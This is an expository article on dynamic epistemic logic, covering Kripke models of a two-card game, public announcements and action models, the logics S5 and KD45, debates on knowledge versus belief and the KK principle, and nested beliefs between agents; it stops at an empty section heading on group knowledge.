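# Dynamic epistemic logic: how it models what agents know and believe, about the world and about each other

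## What is dynamic epistemic logic, and how does it represent what an agent knows?

Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of formal logic that models what agents know or believe, about the world and about each other, and how this changes when something happens. The word "epistemic" comes from the Greek for knowledge, and an agent can be a person, a robot or a computer on a network. The logic provides a way to describe what each agent knows at one moment and to compute the new description after an event, such as a remark to the whole room or a glance at somebody else's card. The subject grew out of philosophy, and computer scientists, game theorists and cognitive scientists now work on it too.

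The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* uses a small card game as its opening example, which shows how to describe a single moment. Ann and Bob each pick up one card, whose face is either red or white. All the backs look alike, so each player can see the colour of their own card but can't tell the colour of the other's. Both cards happen to be red, so Ann knows that her card is red but not whether Bob's is. A logician wants to reach these conclusions by calculation, using a method that also works for harder questions.

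### Building the model

The construction starts by listing the four possible deals, which are rr, rw, wr and ww, with Ann's card first. Each is a possible world, meaning one complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell.

The modeller then draws each agent's arrows, which run from each world to every world the agent could not rule out if the starting world were the real one. If the real world is rr, Ann sees a red card in her hand, which excludes wr and ww and leaves rr and rw. Her arrows from rr therefore go to rw and to rr itself. Bob sees his own red card, which leaves rr and wr. The modeller works out the arrows from the other three worlds in the same way.

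| World | Ann's card | Bob's card | Worlds Ann considers possible there | Worlds Bob considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rr | red | red | rr, rw | rr, wr |
| rw | red | white | rr, rw | rw, ww |
| wr | white | red | wr, ww | rr, wr |
| ww | white | white | wr, ww | rw, ww |

Ann's arrows connect worlds that differ only in Bob's card, and Bob's arrows connect worlds that differ only in Ann's. The model forms a square with rr and rw on the top row and wr and ww on the bottom. Ann's arrows run horizontally and Bob's run vertically.

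The model needs the fourth world, ww, to represent what Bob thinks about Ann, even though both players can see that the cards are not both white. If the modeller deleted ww, an Ann with a white card would consider only wr possible, and so would know that Bob's card is red. Since Bob cannot rule out that Ann's card is white, he would have to think it possible that she knows his colour, which is wrong for this game.

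Logicians call this kind of structure a Kripke model, after Saul Kripke, whose early papers developed the use of possible worlds in logic. Formally, a Kripke model is a triple M = (W, R, V):

- W is a non-empty set of possible worlds.
- R gives each agent a an accessibility relation R_a, which is a set of pairs of worlds. The pair (w, v) belongs to R_a when agent a, at w, considers v possible.
- V gives each basic fact p the set V(p) of worlds where p is true.

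For the cards, W = {rr, rw, wr, ww}. Here a stands for Ann, b for Bob, r_a for "Ann's card is red", and r_b for "Bob's card is red". A card that is not red is white, so these two basic facts are enough. Then V(r_a) = {rr, rw} and V(r_b) = {rr, wr}. The relation R_a contains eight of the sixteen possible pairs of worlds: (rr, rr), (rr, rw), (rw, rr), (rw, rw), and the same four combinations of wr and ww.

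The model alone does not specify how the cards were actually dealt. An epistemic state, which many texts call a pointed model, is a Kripke model with one world marked as the actual one. It is written (M, w), so the card game is the epistemic state (M, rr). Only the modeller can see the mark. If Ann could see it, she would know Bob's card. *Logics of Public Communications* (Plaza, 1989) accordingly describes the logic of knowledge as the logic of an external observer, who may see that something is true even if no agent knows it.

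Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, treat possible worlds as theoretical primitives. An outsider uses them to reason about an example, without assuming that they exist anywhere or that agents have them in mind. The model doesn't include why Ann thinks red and white are the only colours, how confident she is, or what she feels about it.

A world is also more than a list of basic facts. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, show this with a job interview. Alice and a different Bob have agreed to meet at noon, and traffic may delay either of them. Bob, who is going to be late, leaves a message asking a mutual acquaintance, Carol, to warn Alice, but Carol doesn't hear it in time. Bob must now allow for two situations in which Alice is punctual and he is late, one where Carol has warned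 her and one where Carol has not. The basic facts are the same in both, and only the arrows differ. They are still two worlds, because Alice considers it possible that Bob will arrive on time if Carol has not warned her, but not if Carol has.

### The language, and when a formula is true

To ask questions of a model one needs a precise language. Its grammar fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | K_a φ

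The vertical bars separate the ways of building a formula. A formula is a basic fact p, "not" in front of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or K_a in front of a formula, for any agent a. K_a φ means that agent a knows φ, and φ may itself contain a K. The other connectives are abbreviations: φ ∨ ψ ("or") is short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") for ¬φ ∨ ψ, and φ ↔ ψ ("if and only if") for (φ → ψ) ∧ (ψ → φ).

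The notation M, w ⊨ φ means that φ is true at world w of model M. Truth is defined case by case according to the form of the formula, so the truth of a long formula always depends on the truth of shorter ones.

| Formula | True at w in M exactly when |
|---|---|
| p | w belongs to V(p) |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at w |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at w |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true at w |
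| φ → ψ | φ is false at w, or ψ is true at w |
| φ ↔ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at w or both false at w |
| K_a φ | φ is true at every world v such that (w, v) is in R_a |

Only the last row goes beyond ordinary propositional logic. An agent knows something when it holds in every world the agent considers possible, so an agent that considers fewer worlds possible knows more. Belief, written B_a φ, has the same clause but differs from knowledge in the conditions that logicians place on the arrows.

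Three formulas at rr show the definition at work.

The formula K_a r_a, "Ann knows that her card is red", is true at rr because Ann's arrows from rr lead only to rr and rw, and her card is red in both.

The formula **K_a r_b** means "Ann knows that Bob's card is red". The worlds to check are again rr and rw. Bob's card is red at rr but white at rw, and one exception is enough to make the formula false, even though his card is in fact red.

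**K_b (K_a r_a ∨ K_a ¬r_a)** means "Bob knows that Ann knows whether her card is red". From rr, Bob's arrows lead to rr and wr, so he cannot tell which card Ann has. At rr, K_a r_a is true, as calculated above. At wr, Ann considers wr and ww possible, and her card is white in both, so K_a ¬r_a is true. The part in brackets therefore holds in both worlds Bob considers possible, which makes the whole formula true at rr.

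The meaning of a formula in this language depends on where "not" and "or" appear, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues show with variations on the law that every statement is either true or false. K_a p ∨ ¬K_a p is true in every world, because Ann either knows p or does not. K_a (p ∨ ¬p) is also true in every world, because p ∨ ¬p is. But K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, which means "Ann knows whether p", can be false. For example, if p is r_b, the formula is false at rr, where Ann knows neither that Bob's card is red nor that it is not.

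The language can already express what an agent considers possible. Ann considers φ possible when she does not know that φ is false, which in symbols is ¬K_a ¬φ. Logicians abbreviate this as K̂_a φ and call K̂_a the dual of K_a. By the table, K_a ¬φ is true at w when φ is false in every world that a considers possible there, so K̂_a φ is true at w when φ is true in at least one of those worlds. At rr both K̂_a r_b and K̂_a ¬r_b are true, and together these mean that Ann does not know whether Bob's card is red. An agent can consider φ possible without finding it likely or even having thought about it. At rr, Bob considers it possible that Ann's card is white, although it is red, because nothing he has seen excludes it.

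Under the clause for K_a, every agent knows every logical truth, however long and complicated, because a logical truth holds in every world. Agents also know everything that follows from what they know. For example, if φ and φ → ψ both hold throughout the worlds Ann considers possible, then ψ does too. Readers tend to object to this property, called logical omniscience, since nobody has it. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, accept it in much of their work by treating knowledge as something an outside analyst ascribes to an agent. On that reading, an agent need not compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it, and it makes sense to ascribe knowledge even to a wire in a computer. They concede that the reading fails where an agent must act on its knowledge, and that nobody can hope to build a logically omniscient robot.

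Baltag and colleagues compare the idealisation to studying motion on a frictionless plane, which is easier than studying real motion and still useful. They also defend it on more practical grounds, arguing that someone planning against an opponent, in a game or a war, does well to assume that the opponent has worked out everything possible. But they warn that it is unsafe to assume the same of oneself or one's allies.

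### What "dynamic" adds

Suppose that in the card game Ann now truthfully tells Bob, "I have a red card." With only two cards, a modeller could easily work out who now knows what and draw a new model. But then the modeller, not the logic, would have worked out how the remark changes what the players know, and the new model would only record the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes such results as "hard wired" from the start.

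Dynamic epistemic logic represents changes in what agents know with formulas of the form [A]φ, which mean that φ is true after event A. To check whether [A]φ is true at (M, w), we apply A to M, which gives a new epistemic state (M′, w′), and check whether φ is true there. When A is Ann's remark, applying it removes every world in which her card is not red, so wr and ww are deleted, while rr and rw remain with any arrows between them.

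Before the remark, K_b r_a is false at rr, because Bob also considers wr possible. After it, Bob considers only rr possible at rr, so K_b r_a is true. Hence [A]K_b r_a was already true at rr in the original model of four worlds. Ann's arrows between rr and rw are still in place, so she still does not know Bob's card. The remark changes no basic facts, though later versions of the logic also cover events that do.

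Evaluating K_a means following the arrows within one model, whereas evaluating [A] means moving from one model to another. A sequence of [A] operators represents a sequence of events, so we can check whether the order of two remarks matters by swapping their operators and calculating again.

Dynamic epistemic logic can model events that look different to different people. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) considers three children, two of whom have dirty foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own, and all of them know that at least one is dirty. A model of this situation has seven worlds. The clean child then pretends to fall asleep and thinks she hears the other two whispering. They really are telling each other that neither knows whether their own forehead is dirty, and they believe she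 is asleep. The model of what everyone now thinks has 24 worlds. Drawing it by hand is laborious, and checking it is even harder. The paper represents the whispering as a graph of four possible events, called an action model, instead of justifying the worlds one by one. A general operation, the product update, then combines the four events with the seven worlds to produce the 24.

The modeller still has to decide which events belong in the graph and who can tell them apart. Baltag, Moss and Solecki report that they went through several versions before arriving at their formulation of another scenario, in which the two sides of a table stare each other down. But because the event is described separately from the situation, the same graph of events applies to any starting model, and the modeller does not have to work through the whole case again each time.

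### How the field came about

The formal logic of knowledge goes back at least to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on the subject, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962, and the idea that knowing something means it is true in all the situations compatible with one's information comes from his work. Most historians of the field call Hintikka its founder, but according to Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, he thought von Wright deserved the credit. The philosophers of the 1960s argued mainly about which principles knowledge obeys, and they usually considered a single knower. Groups became a central topic when economists and computer scientists took up the subject, because bargaining and computer networks depend on what the parties know about each other.

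The dynamic part begins in 1989 with Plaza, who observed that the logics of the day could describe static states of knowledge but not how knowledge changes when agents communicate. Plaza added a new connective, written +. The formula φ + ψ is true when φ is true now and ψ is true in the model that remains after deleting every world where φ is false. Plaza used it to solve puzzles in which people learn from one another's public admissions of ignorance. The logic covered only statements that everyone hears, not whispers to one person. The paper first appeared in the proceedings of a symposium on intelligent systems. *Synthese* reprinted it in 2007 with a commentary, *Comments to 'logics of public communications'*, which notes that the literature routinely cites the paper and that the original volume is hard to find.

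Gerbrandy and Groeneveld developed a similar logic independently of Plaza in *Reasoning about Information Change* (1997), starting from the study of how sentences update a listener's information. They allowed announcements to a subgroup while the rest of the group suspects nothing. They also dropped the requirement that an announcement be true. Its hearers only have to take it to be true, so an agent can end up ruling out the actual world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes theirs a logic of changing belief more than of changing knowledge. Hans van Ditmarsch, inspired by their work, instead wrote a logic for games such as Clue and Battleships, in which players keep secrets but never deceive one another.

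Baltag, Moss and Solecki presented the first version of their paper at a conference in 1998. Their main idea was to use one Kripke structure for what agents do not know about the situation and another for what they do not know about the event taking place. Different graphs then represent public remarks, private messages and partly overheard whispers, and the same rule applies to all of them. The simplest case is a public announcement, whose graph has a single event that everyone recognises. This approach became so dominant that many researchers use "dynamic epistemic logic" to mean it alone.

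Computer scientists had meanwhile developed another way to handle change. In the systems of Fagin and colleagues, one model contains every run, or complete history the system could go through, and knowledge changes as time passes along a run. Dynamic epistemic logic keeps only the present situation in the model and uses operators to build the next model when an event occurs.

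## What separates knowledge from belief?

K_a and B_a have the same truth clause, so knowledge and belief differ only in which arrows the accessibility relation contains. If every world has an arrow to itself, the agent always considers the real situation possible and cannot be wrong, so the operator behaves like "knows". If some worlds lack that arrow, the agent can be wrong there, and the operator behaves like "believes".

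Philosophers have usually distinguished knowledge from belief by what justifies a belief or how the believer came by it. The truth clause for knowledge and belief doesn't include reasons or evidence. Logicians instead ask which general principles knowledge and belief obey, and each of the main principles corresponds to a condition on the arrows between possible worlds.

### Four properties of the arrows

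| Property of R_a | Condition, for all worlds w, v and u | Principle | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | w has an arrow to itself | Truth | K_a φ → φ |
| Serial | w has an arrow to at least one world | Consistency | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ |
| Transitive | if w has an arrow to v, and v to u, then w has one to u | Positive introspection | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ |
| Euclidean | if w has arrows to v and to u, then v has one to u | Negative introspection | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ |

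Each of these formulas can be stated for either knowledge or belief. Positive introspection for belief, for example, means that an agent who believes φ also believes that it believes φ.

To state the match exactly, we need the notion of a frame, which is a Kripke model without its record of basic facts, or the pair (W, R). A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world however the basic facts are distributed. We need frames because a single model can satisfy a principle only because of how its basic facts happen to be distributed. For example, suppose two worlds have the same basic facts and each has one arrow, leading to the other. Neither world has an arrow to itself, yet whatever the agent knows at either world is true there, because the two worlds agree on every formula.

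The truth principle is valid on a frame exactly when the relation R_a is reflexive. Suppose first that R_a is reflexive and that K_a φ is true at some world w. Then φ is true at every world that a's arrows lead to from w. Because R_a is reflexive, one of those arrows leads back to w, so φ is true at w. This works for any world, any φ and any distribution of facts, so K_a φ → φ is valid on the frame.

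Suppose that R_a is not reflexive, so some world w has no arrow to itself. Let p be true at exactly the worlds that a considers possible at w. Then K_a p is true at w. But w is not one of those worlds, so p is false at w, and K_a p → p fails there. The principle is therefore valid only on reflexive frames.

Seriality, the requirement that every world have at least one outgoing arrow, rules out contradictory beliefs. At a world with no outgoing arrows, every formula holds in every world the agent considers possible, because no world could be an exception. The agent therefore believes both p and ¬p. One arrow prevents this, since no world makes both true.

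Suppose that a's arrows are transitive, that K_a φ is true at w, and that a considers v possible at w. Then a's arrows from v lead only to worlds that a considers possible at w, and φ is true in all of them. So K_a φ is true at v. Since v could be any world a considers possible at w, K_a K_a φ is true at w.

The Euclidean case is similar. If K_a φ is false at w, then a considers some world u possible where φ is false. Every world v that a considers possible at w has an arrow to u, so K_a φ is false at v too, and a knows at w that it does not know φ. If the condition fails, so that w has arrows to v and u but v has none to u, we can make p false at u and true everywhere else. Then a does not know p at w, but considers v possible, where it does know p.

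### S5 and KD45

S5 is the usual logic of knowledge. It consists of propositional logic, the distribution principle K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ), truth, positive introspection and negative introspection. Its two rules of inference are to infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and to infer K_a φ from a theorem φ. The distribution principle and the second rule hold on every frame, and they are the source of logical omniscience.

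KD45, the usual logic of belief, replaces S5's truth axiom with the weaker principle of consistency. Its name lists its axioms: K for distribution over implication, D for consistency, 4 for positive introspection and 5 for negative introspection. A formula is a theorem of S5 exactly when it is true throughout every model whose relations are reflexive, transitive and Euclidean. The same holds for KD45, with serial relations in place of reflexive ones.

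In S5 the arrows always run both ways. If w has an arrow to v, it also has one to itself, and the Euclidean condition then gives v an arrow back to w. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, notes that the logic usually gets its symmetry this way. An S5 relation therefore divides the worlds into separate cells, within which every world has an arrow to every other. In the card game, Ann's cells are {rr, rw} and {wr, ww}, one for each colour she might see in her hand.

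A KD45 relation also has cells, but the actual world may lie outside the cell its arrows lead to. The smallest example has two worlds. Suppose a museum has closed early but the agent is sure it is open. Let p be "the museum is open", which is false at the actual world w and true at the other world v. One arrow runs from w to v and another from v to itself.

This relation is serial, because each world has an arrow. It is transitive and Euclidean, because every arrow ends at v and v has an arrow to itself. It is not reflexive, because w has no arrow to itself. Three calculations at w give the agent's state of mind:

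- B_a p is true, because v is the only world the agent considers possible and p is true there.
- p is false, so the agent is wrong.
- B_a(B_a p → p), "the agent believes that if it believes p, then p is true", is also true. At v the agent believes p, and p is true, so the formula in brackets holds there.

In any KD45 model, the agent believes that all its beliefs are true. Every world the agent considers possible has an arrow to itself, as we can see by taking v and u in the Euclidean condition to be the same world. So everything the agent believes at such a world is true there. This is a strong idealisation, because a modest person may well think that at least one of their many beliefs is mistaken, and KD45 cannot model such a person.

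If we added an arrow from w to itself, the relation would be reflexive. The agent would then consider it possible that the museum is closed, so B_a p would be false at w and the agent would no longer hold the mistaken belief.

### Giving one agent both

Many applications need to describe what one agent knows and what it merely believes, so the model needs two relations for that agent, one for K_a and one for B_a. A modeller might then adopt four principles that each look reasonable:

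- Knowledge implies belief: K_a φ → B_a φ.
- Knowledge has negative introspection: ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ.
- Belief is consistent: an agent never believes both φ and ¬φ.
- Believing implies believing that one knows: B_a φ → B_a K_a φ.

The last principle fits a strong kind of belief, the certainty of someone who has no doubt. Such people think they know whatever they are certain of. Together, however, the four principles imply that an agent knows everything it believes.

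| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B_a φ | Assumption |
| 2 | ¬K_a φ | Assumption, which the next steps refute |
| 3 | B_a K_a φ | Step 1, since believing implies believing that one knows |
| 4 | K_a ¬K_a φ | Step 2, by negative introspection |
| 5 | B_a ¬K_a φ | Step 4, since knowledge implies belief |
| 6 | Contradiction | Steps 3 and 5, since belief is consistent |

So if the agent believes φ, it must know φ. Knowledge implies truth, so the agent has no false beliefs, and the museum example becomes impossible. Since knowledge also implies belief, the two operators mean the same thing.

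The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), traces the argument to the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen, who published it in 1978. Halpern lists three ways to block it, each of which gives up or weakens one principle and keeps the rest. The museum example's two worlds are enough to compare them. The modeller keeps the belief arrows and adds arrows for knowledge. In all three cases, p is false at w, and the agent there believes p but does not know p.

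| Principle that gives way | Arrows for knowledge | K_a ¬K_a p at w | B_a K_a p at w | B_a ¬K_a p at w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative introspection | w to w, w to v, v to v | false | true | false |
| Believing implies believing that one knows | all four | true | false | true |
| Knowledge implies belief, for formulas about knowledge | all four, but only v to v inside B_a | true | true | false |

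### Giving up negative introspection

In *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker drops negative introspection. Someone who is certain of a falsehood does not know it, because knowledge implies truth. But if she knew that she did not know it, her beliefs would be inconsistent. In the museum example, the agent at w considers v possible, and at v it knows that the museum is open, so at w it cannot rule out that it knows this.

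Stalnaker's knowledge operator obeys truth and positive introspection, a combination called S4. His belief operator is consistent, follows from knowledge, and satisfies the principle that believing implies believing that one knows. The agent also knows what it believes and what it does not believe. From these principles he derives a definition of belief:

B_a φ ↔ ¬K_a ¬K_a φ

*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves that an agent believes φ exactly when it does not know that it does not know φ. Suppose the agent believes φ. Then it believes that it knows φ, so by consistency it does not believe that it does not know φ. Since knowledge implies belief, it does not know that it does not know φ. Conversely, suppose the agent does not believe φ. Then it knows that it does not believe φ. It also knows that knowledge implies belief, so it knows that it does not know φ.

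The first half of this proof follows the collapse argument up to its last step, which uses negative introspection to get from "the agent does not know that it does not know φ" to "the agent knows φ". Without that step, the argument ends with a definition of belief.

If we rewrite the consistency of belief using this definition, it becomes a principle about knowledge alone:

¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ

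Adding this to S4 gives the logic S4.2. Its accessibility relations are reflexive, transitive and confluent, where confluent means that if an agent considers two worlds possible, some world is possible from both. S4.2 together with the definition of belief has exactly the same theorems as Stalnaker's axioms. Its theorems about belief alone are exactly those of KD45, the usual logic of belief, so KD45 doesn't have to be assumed separately.

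Knowledge in this system requires more than true belief. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows this with a model of three worlds, w1, w2 and w3, where p is true at w1 and w3 and false at w2. Knowledge arrows run from w1 to all three worlds, from w2 to itself and w3, and from w3 to itself. At w3 the agent knows p, so at w1 it believes p, and p is true there. But the agent at w1 cannot rule out w2, so it does not know p. More generally, suppose that an agent believes whatever it knows, that it knows what it believes, and that knowledge obeys only principles that hold in S5. *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief* proves that these assumptions do not yield any explicit definition of knowledge in terms of belief.

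Stalnaker's approach fits only a very strong kind of belief. People often say they believe the train leaves at six but don't know it, and in his system nobody could believe that of themselves. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) raises a different objection, that his principles seem plausible only because they mix two senses of "know". In one sense, an agent knows what its present evidence establishes. In the other, it "knows" whatever it could come to know from evidence available to be found. The paper gives each sense its own operator.

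### Keeping S5 for knowledge

A modeller who wants S5 knowledge can instead drop the principle that believing implies believing that one knows. This suits the train example, and Halpern favours it because he finds it relatively easy to model situations this way. His single-agent version has a set W of worlds consistent with the agent's information and a non-empty subset W′ to which the agent gives probability 1. The agent knows what is true throughout W and believes what is true throughout W′. It has a false belief only if it gives the actual world probability 0. In an earlier paper, *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty*, Halpern shows that if every world has positive probability, certainty itself obeys S5. Models that rank worlds and define belief as truth in the most plausible ones work similarly.

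Halpern also examines whether one could keep both S5 and the principle that believing implies believing that one knows. The principle that knowledge implies belief must then be weakened, but it can still hold for objective formulas, those that contain no K or B. This restriction blocks step 5 of the collapse argument, which applies the principle to ¬K_a φ, a formula that is not objective. According to Halpern, Lenzen's arguments for the principle all concern objective formulas, and it is far from clear what would justify a belief such as "I do not know p".

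To make this work, Halpern evaluates formulas inside B_a as if W′ were the whole set of possible worlds, so the agent's knowledge and beliefs appear to it to coincide. The resulting logic allows false beliefs, and he proves that it is sound and complete. But in the museum example, the agent now knows that it does not know the museum is open, yet is certain that it does know. That is tolerable if "knows" describes the information an outside observer ascribes to the agent, but much harder to accept if the agent is supposed to be able to report what it knows. Halpern's view is that no single notion of knowledge is right, and that the choice depends on the application.

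### Does knowing imply knowing that one knows?

People can be certain of things that are false, which is a reason to doubt that negative introspection holds for them, even though computer scientists and game theorists routinely use S5. Positive introspection, which philosophers call the KK principle, has had more support. Hintikka defended it in *Knowledge and Belief*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument from a clarification he published in 1970.

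Evidence is conclusive if, once someone has it, no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence and Ann knows p, her evidence must rule out that she does not know p. Otherwise, further inquiry could reveal to her that she does not know p, which would give her a reason to stop believing it, since one should not believe what one does not know. Ann's evidence therefore allows her to know that she knows p.

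The argument depends on the claim that one should not believe what one does not know, and anyone with a more relaxed notion of belief can reject that claim. Hintikka said that the argument applied only to a strong, idealised concept of knowledge, so he was not troubled by the objection that animals and young children know things without having the concept of knowledge. He had doubts even about the strong concept, because evidence that makes further inquiry pointless also ends discussion.

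Whether the principle holds for ordinary knowledge depends partly on what knowledge is. If a true belief becomes knowledge because of something the person can find by reflection, we would expect someone who knows p to be able to tell that they know it. If it becomes knowledge because a reliable process produced it, the person may have no way of checking that the process is reliable, and can know p without knowing that they do.

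In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), Timothy Williamson argues from the limits of perception that an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. His simplest model has three worlds in a row, x, y and z. Each has an arrow to itself and to its neighbours, so the relation is reflexive. It is not transitive, because x has an arrow to y and y has one to z, but x has none to z. Let p be true at x and y and false at z. At x the agent knows p, because it considers only x and y possible. At y it does not know p, because it also considers z possible. So at x the agent knows p but considers it possible that it does not, and therefore does not know that it knows p.

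Williamson adds probabilities by treating all the worlds as equally likely before the agent has any evidence. At x, the probability that the agent knows p, given its evidence, is one half, because the agent knows p in only one of the two worlds it considers possible. Replacing y with 99 copies of itself lowers this probability to one in a hundred. Adding more copies can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, although the agent still knows p at x.

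Williamson concedes that a diagram does not prove that anyone is ever in such a situation. For that, he uses an example from his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which Sharon and Spectre (2008) set out step by step in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*. Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can judge its height only roughly, but well enough to know that it is not 60 inches tall. He also knows that his eyesight is limited, so that if the tree were i + 1 inches tall, he could not know that it was not i inches tall. It follows that if he knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. This is a margin-for-error principle.

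Now suppose that the KK principle holds and that Magoo knows whatever follows from what he knows. He knows that the tree is not 60 inches tall, so he knows that he knows this. Combining that with the margin for error, he can deduce that the tree is not 61 inches tall. The same reasoning then excludes 62 inches, and after 606 rounds Magoo knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is false. At least one assumption must therefore be wrong, and Williamson holds that the KK principle is the least plausible. Without it the reasoning stops, because each round requires Magoo to know that he knows the result of the previous one. The card game doesn't have this problem, since Ann can tell red from white without any margin for error.

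Sharon and Spectre reply that the margin-for-error principle is ambiguous. As a general claim it is false, because it implies that Magoo could never know a tree's height, even after measuring it. It holds only for what he knows just by looking. If he knows by looking that the tree is not 60 inches tall, he can infer that it is not 61. But the principle does not apply to this new fact, because he knows it partly by inference. The chain therefore stops after one inch, without a contradiction. One could repair the argument by extending the margin to whatever Magoo infers from what he sees. Sharon and Spectre answer that the limits of his eyesight give no reason to accept this extension, so a defender of the KK principle can attribute the contradiction to the extension.

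Others have made similar replies. In *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* (2009), Dokic and Égré separate perceptual from non-perceptual knowledge and argue that the KK principle and the margin for error can both hold if each applies to the right kind. In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* (2023), Cohen argues that a margin for error describes what an agent learns from one inexact observation rather than everything the agent knows. These replies considerably weaken the tree argument but give no positive reason to accept the KK principle.

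Williamson has a broader argument that does not involve inference from eyesight. Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon, paying close attention throughout. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, then they must still feel cold a millisecond later, because otherwise their belief would have come too close to being false to count as knowledge. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they know it. Then the feeling would last from each millisecond to the next, and they would still feel cold at noon, when in fact they feel hot. So at some moment they feel cold without being in a position to know it. The same reasoning applies to any condition that one can gain or lose gradually, including knowing something.

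Defenders of self-knowledge mostly attack the millisecond step, as Srinivasan notes in *Are We Luminous?* (2013). Berker, in *Luminosity Regained* (2008), objects that the argument works only if a condition and one's beliefs about it can diverge radically even under ideal reflection. This objection may protect feelings such as cold or pain, but it does less for the KK principle, because people plainly can believe that they know something when they do not. Another reply denies that knowledge must be safe from error in nearby cases. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone who drinks pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it with a tasteless toxin if she had lost. The drinker still seems to know that the water is pure, although the belief could easily have been false.

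Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, argue that knowing p normally puts a person in a position to know that they know it, even if knowledge is a matter of reliability. They begin with the oddness of asserting that it is raining while taking no stance on whether one knows that it is. They suggest that people can find out what they know by considering the world instead of themselves. To decide whether to take an address book on holiday, a person runs through their friends' addresses and concludes that they know them all. The rule is "if p, believe that you know p". Applying it to a p that one knows can never lead to a false belief, just as inferring "p or q" from a known p cannot. Das and Salow make exceptions for people who lack the concept of knowledge or cannot use what they know in reasoning. Their principle is weaker than K_a φ → K_a K_a φ, which requires the agent to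 have the further knowledge already.

The dispute also affects Stalnaker's definition of belief, on which believing something means not knowing that one does not know it. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that his axioms still yield KD45 for belief without positive introspection for knowledge. But if one starts from the definition instead and requires only that the relations be reflexive and confluent, an agent can believe two claims without believing their conjunction. Suppose an agent's arrows lead from the actual world to itself and to two others. In one of these the agent knows p but not q, and in the other it knows q but not p. Arrows lead from both to a fourth world where it knows both, but the actual world has no arrow to it. The agent then believes p and believes q, but does not believe "p and q". With positive introspection, the actual world would have an arrow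 to the fourth world, and the agent would believe the conjunction.

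## How are beliefs about other agents' beliefs represented?

An agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs depend on the worlds reached by following one of its own arrows and then one of the other agent's. The formula B_a B_b p, "a believes that b believes p", is true at a world w when B_b p is true at every world a considers possible at w. This means p must be true at every world we can reach from w by following an a-arrow and then a b-arrow. We check whether an agent knows that it knows something in the same way, except that both arrows are its own.

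The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of K or B operators nested inside one another. A basic fact has depth 0. Putting "not" in front of a formula leaves its depth unchanged, joining two formulas with "and" gives the larger of their depths, and putting K_a or B_a in front adds one. So K_a r_a ∧ K_b r_b has depth 1, because neither operator is inside the other, while K_b (K_a r_a ∨ K_a ¬r_a) has depth 2.

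Ordinary conversation can easily go deeper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown, sees her glare and apologises, saying it was his fault. He already knew this and could tell from her face that she knew it too. After the apology, he also knows that she knows that he knows it, which a formula of depth 3 expresses.

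### A model with three worlds

Suppose a and b are waiting for a train, and let p be "the train is cancelled". Agent a has just read this in a private message. Agent b did not notice the message and assumes that neither of them has any news. Three worlds are enough to represent this.

| World | p | Worlds a considers possible there | Worlds b considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (actual) | true | x | y, z |
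| y | true | y, z | y, z |
| z | false | y, z | y, z |

Both relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean, so this is a KD45 model of belief. No b-arrow leads to x, the actual world, so b has ruled it out. The basic facts are the same at x and y, but at x, agent a has read the message, and at y, nobody has.

To evaluate a nested formula, we can start with its smallest parts and work outwards, recording where each part is true.

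| Formula | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false |
| B_a p | true | false | false |
| ¬B_a p | false | true | true |
| B_b ¬B_a p | true | true | true |
| B_a p ∧ B_b ¬B_a p | true | false | false |
| B_a (B_a p ∧ B_b ¬B_a p) | true | false | false |

At x, agent a believes p, because its only arrow from x leads back to x. Agent b wrongly believes that a does not believe p, because b considers only y and z possible, and a is undecided at both. The last row has depth 3 and means that a believes that b has this false belief.

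We could continue the table to any depth without adding a world. A formula that puts a string of B operators in front of p is true at x if they are all B_a, because the route never leaves x. If any of them is B_b, the formula is false at x. The b-arrows lead to y and z, and from either of these both agents have arrows to z, so some route ends at z, where p is false. The three worlds therefore determine the answers to infinitely many questions about what a and b think of each other, and the modeller cannot leave the deeper ones open, even when nobody knows what the people concerned believe at depth 9.

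### What a group knows

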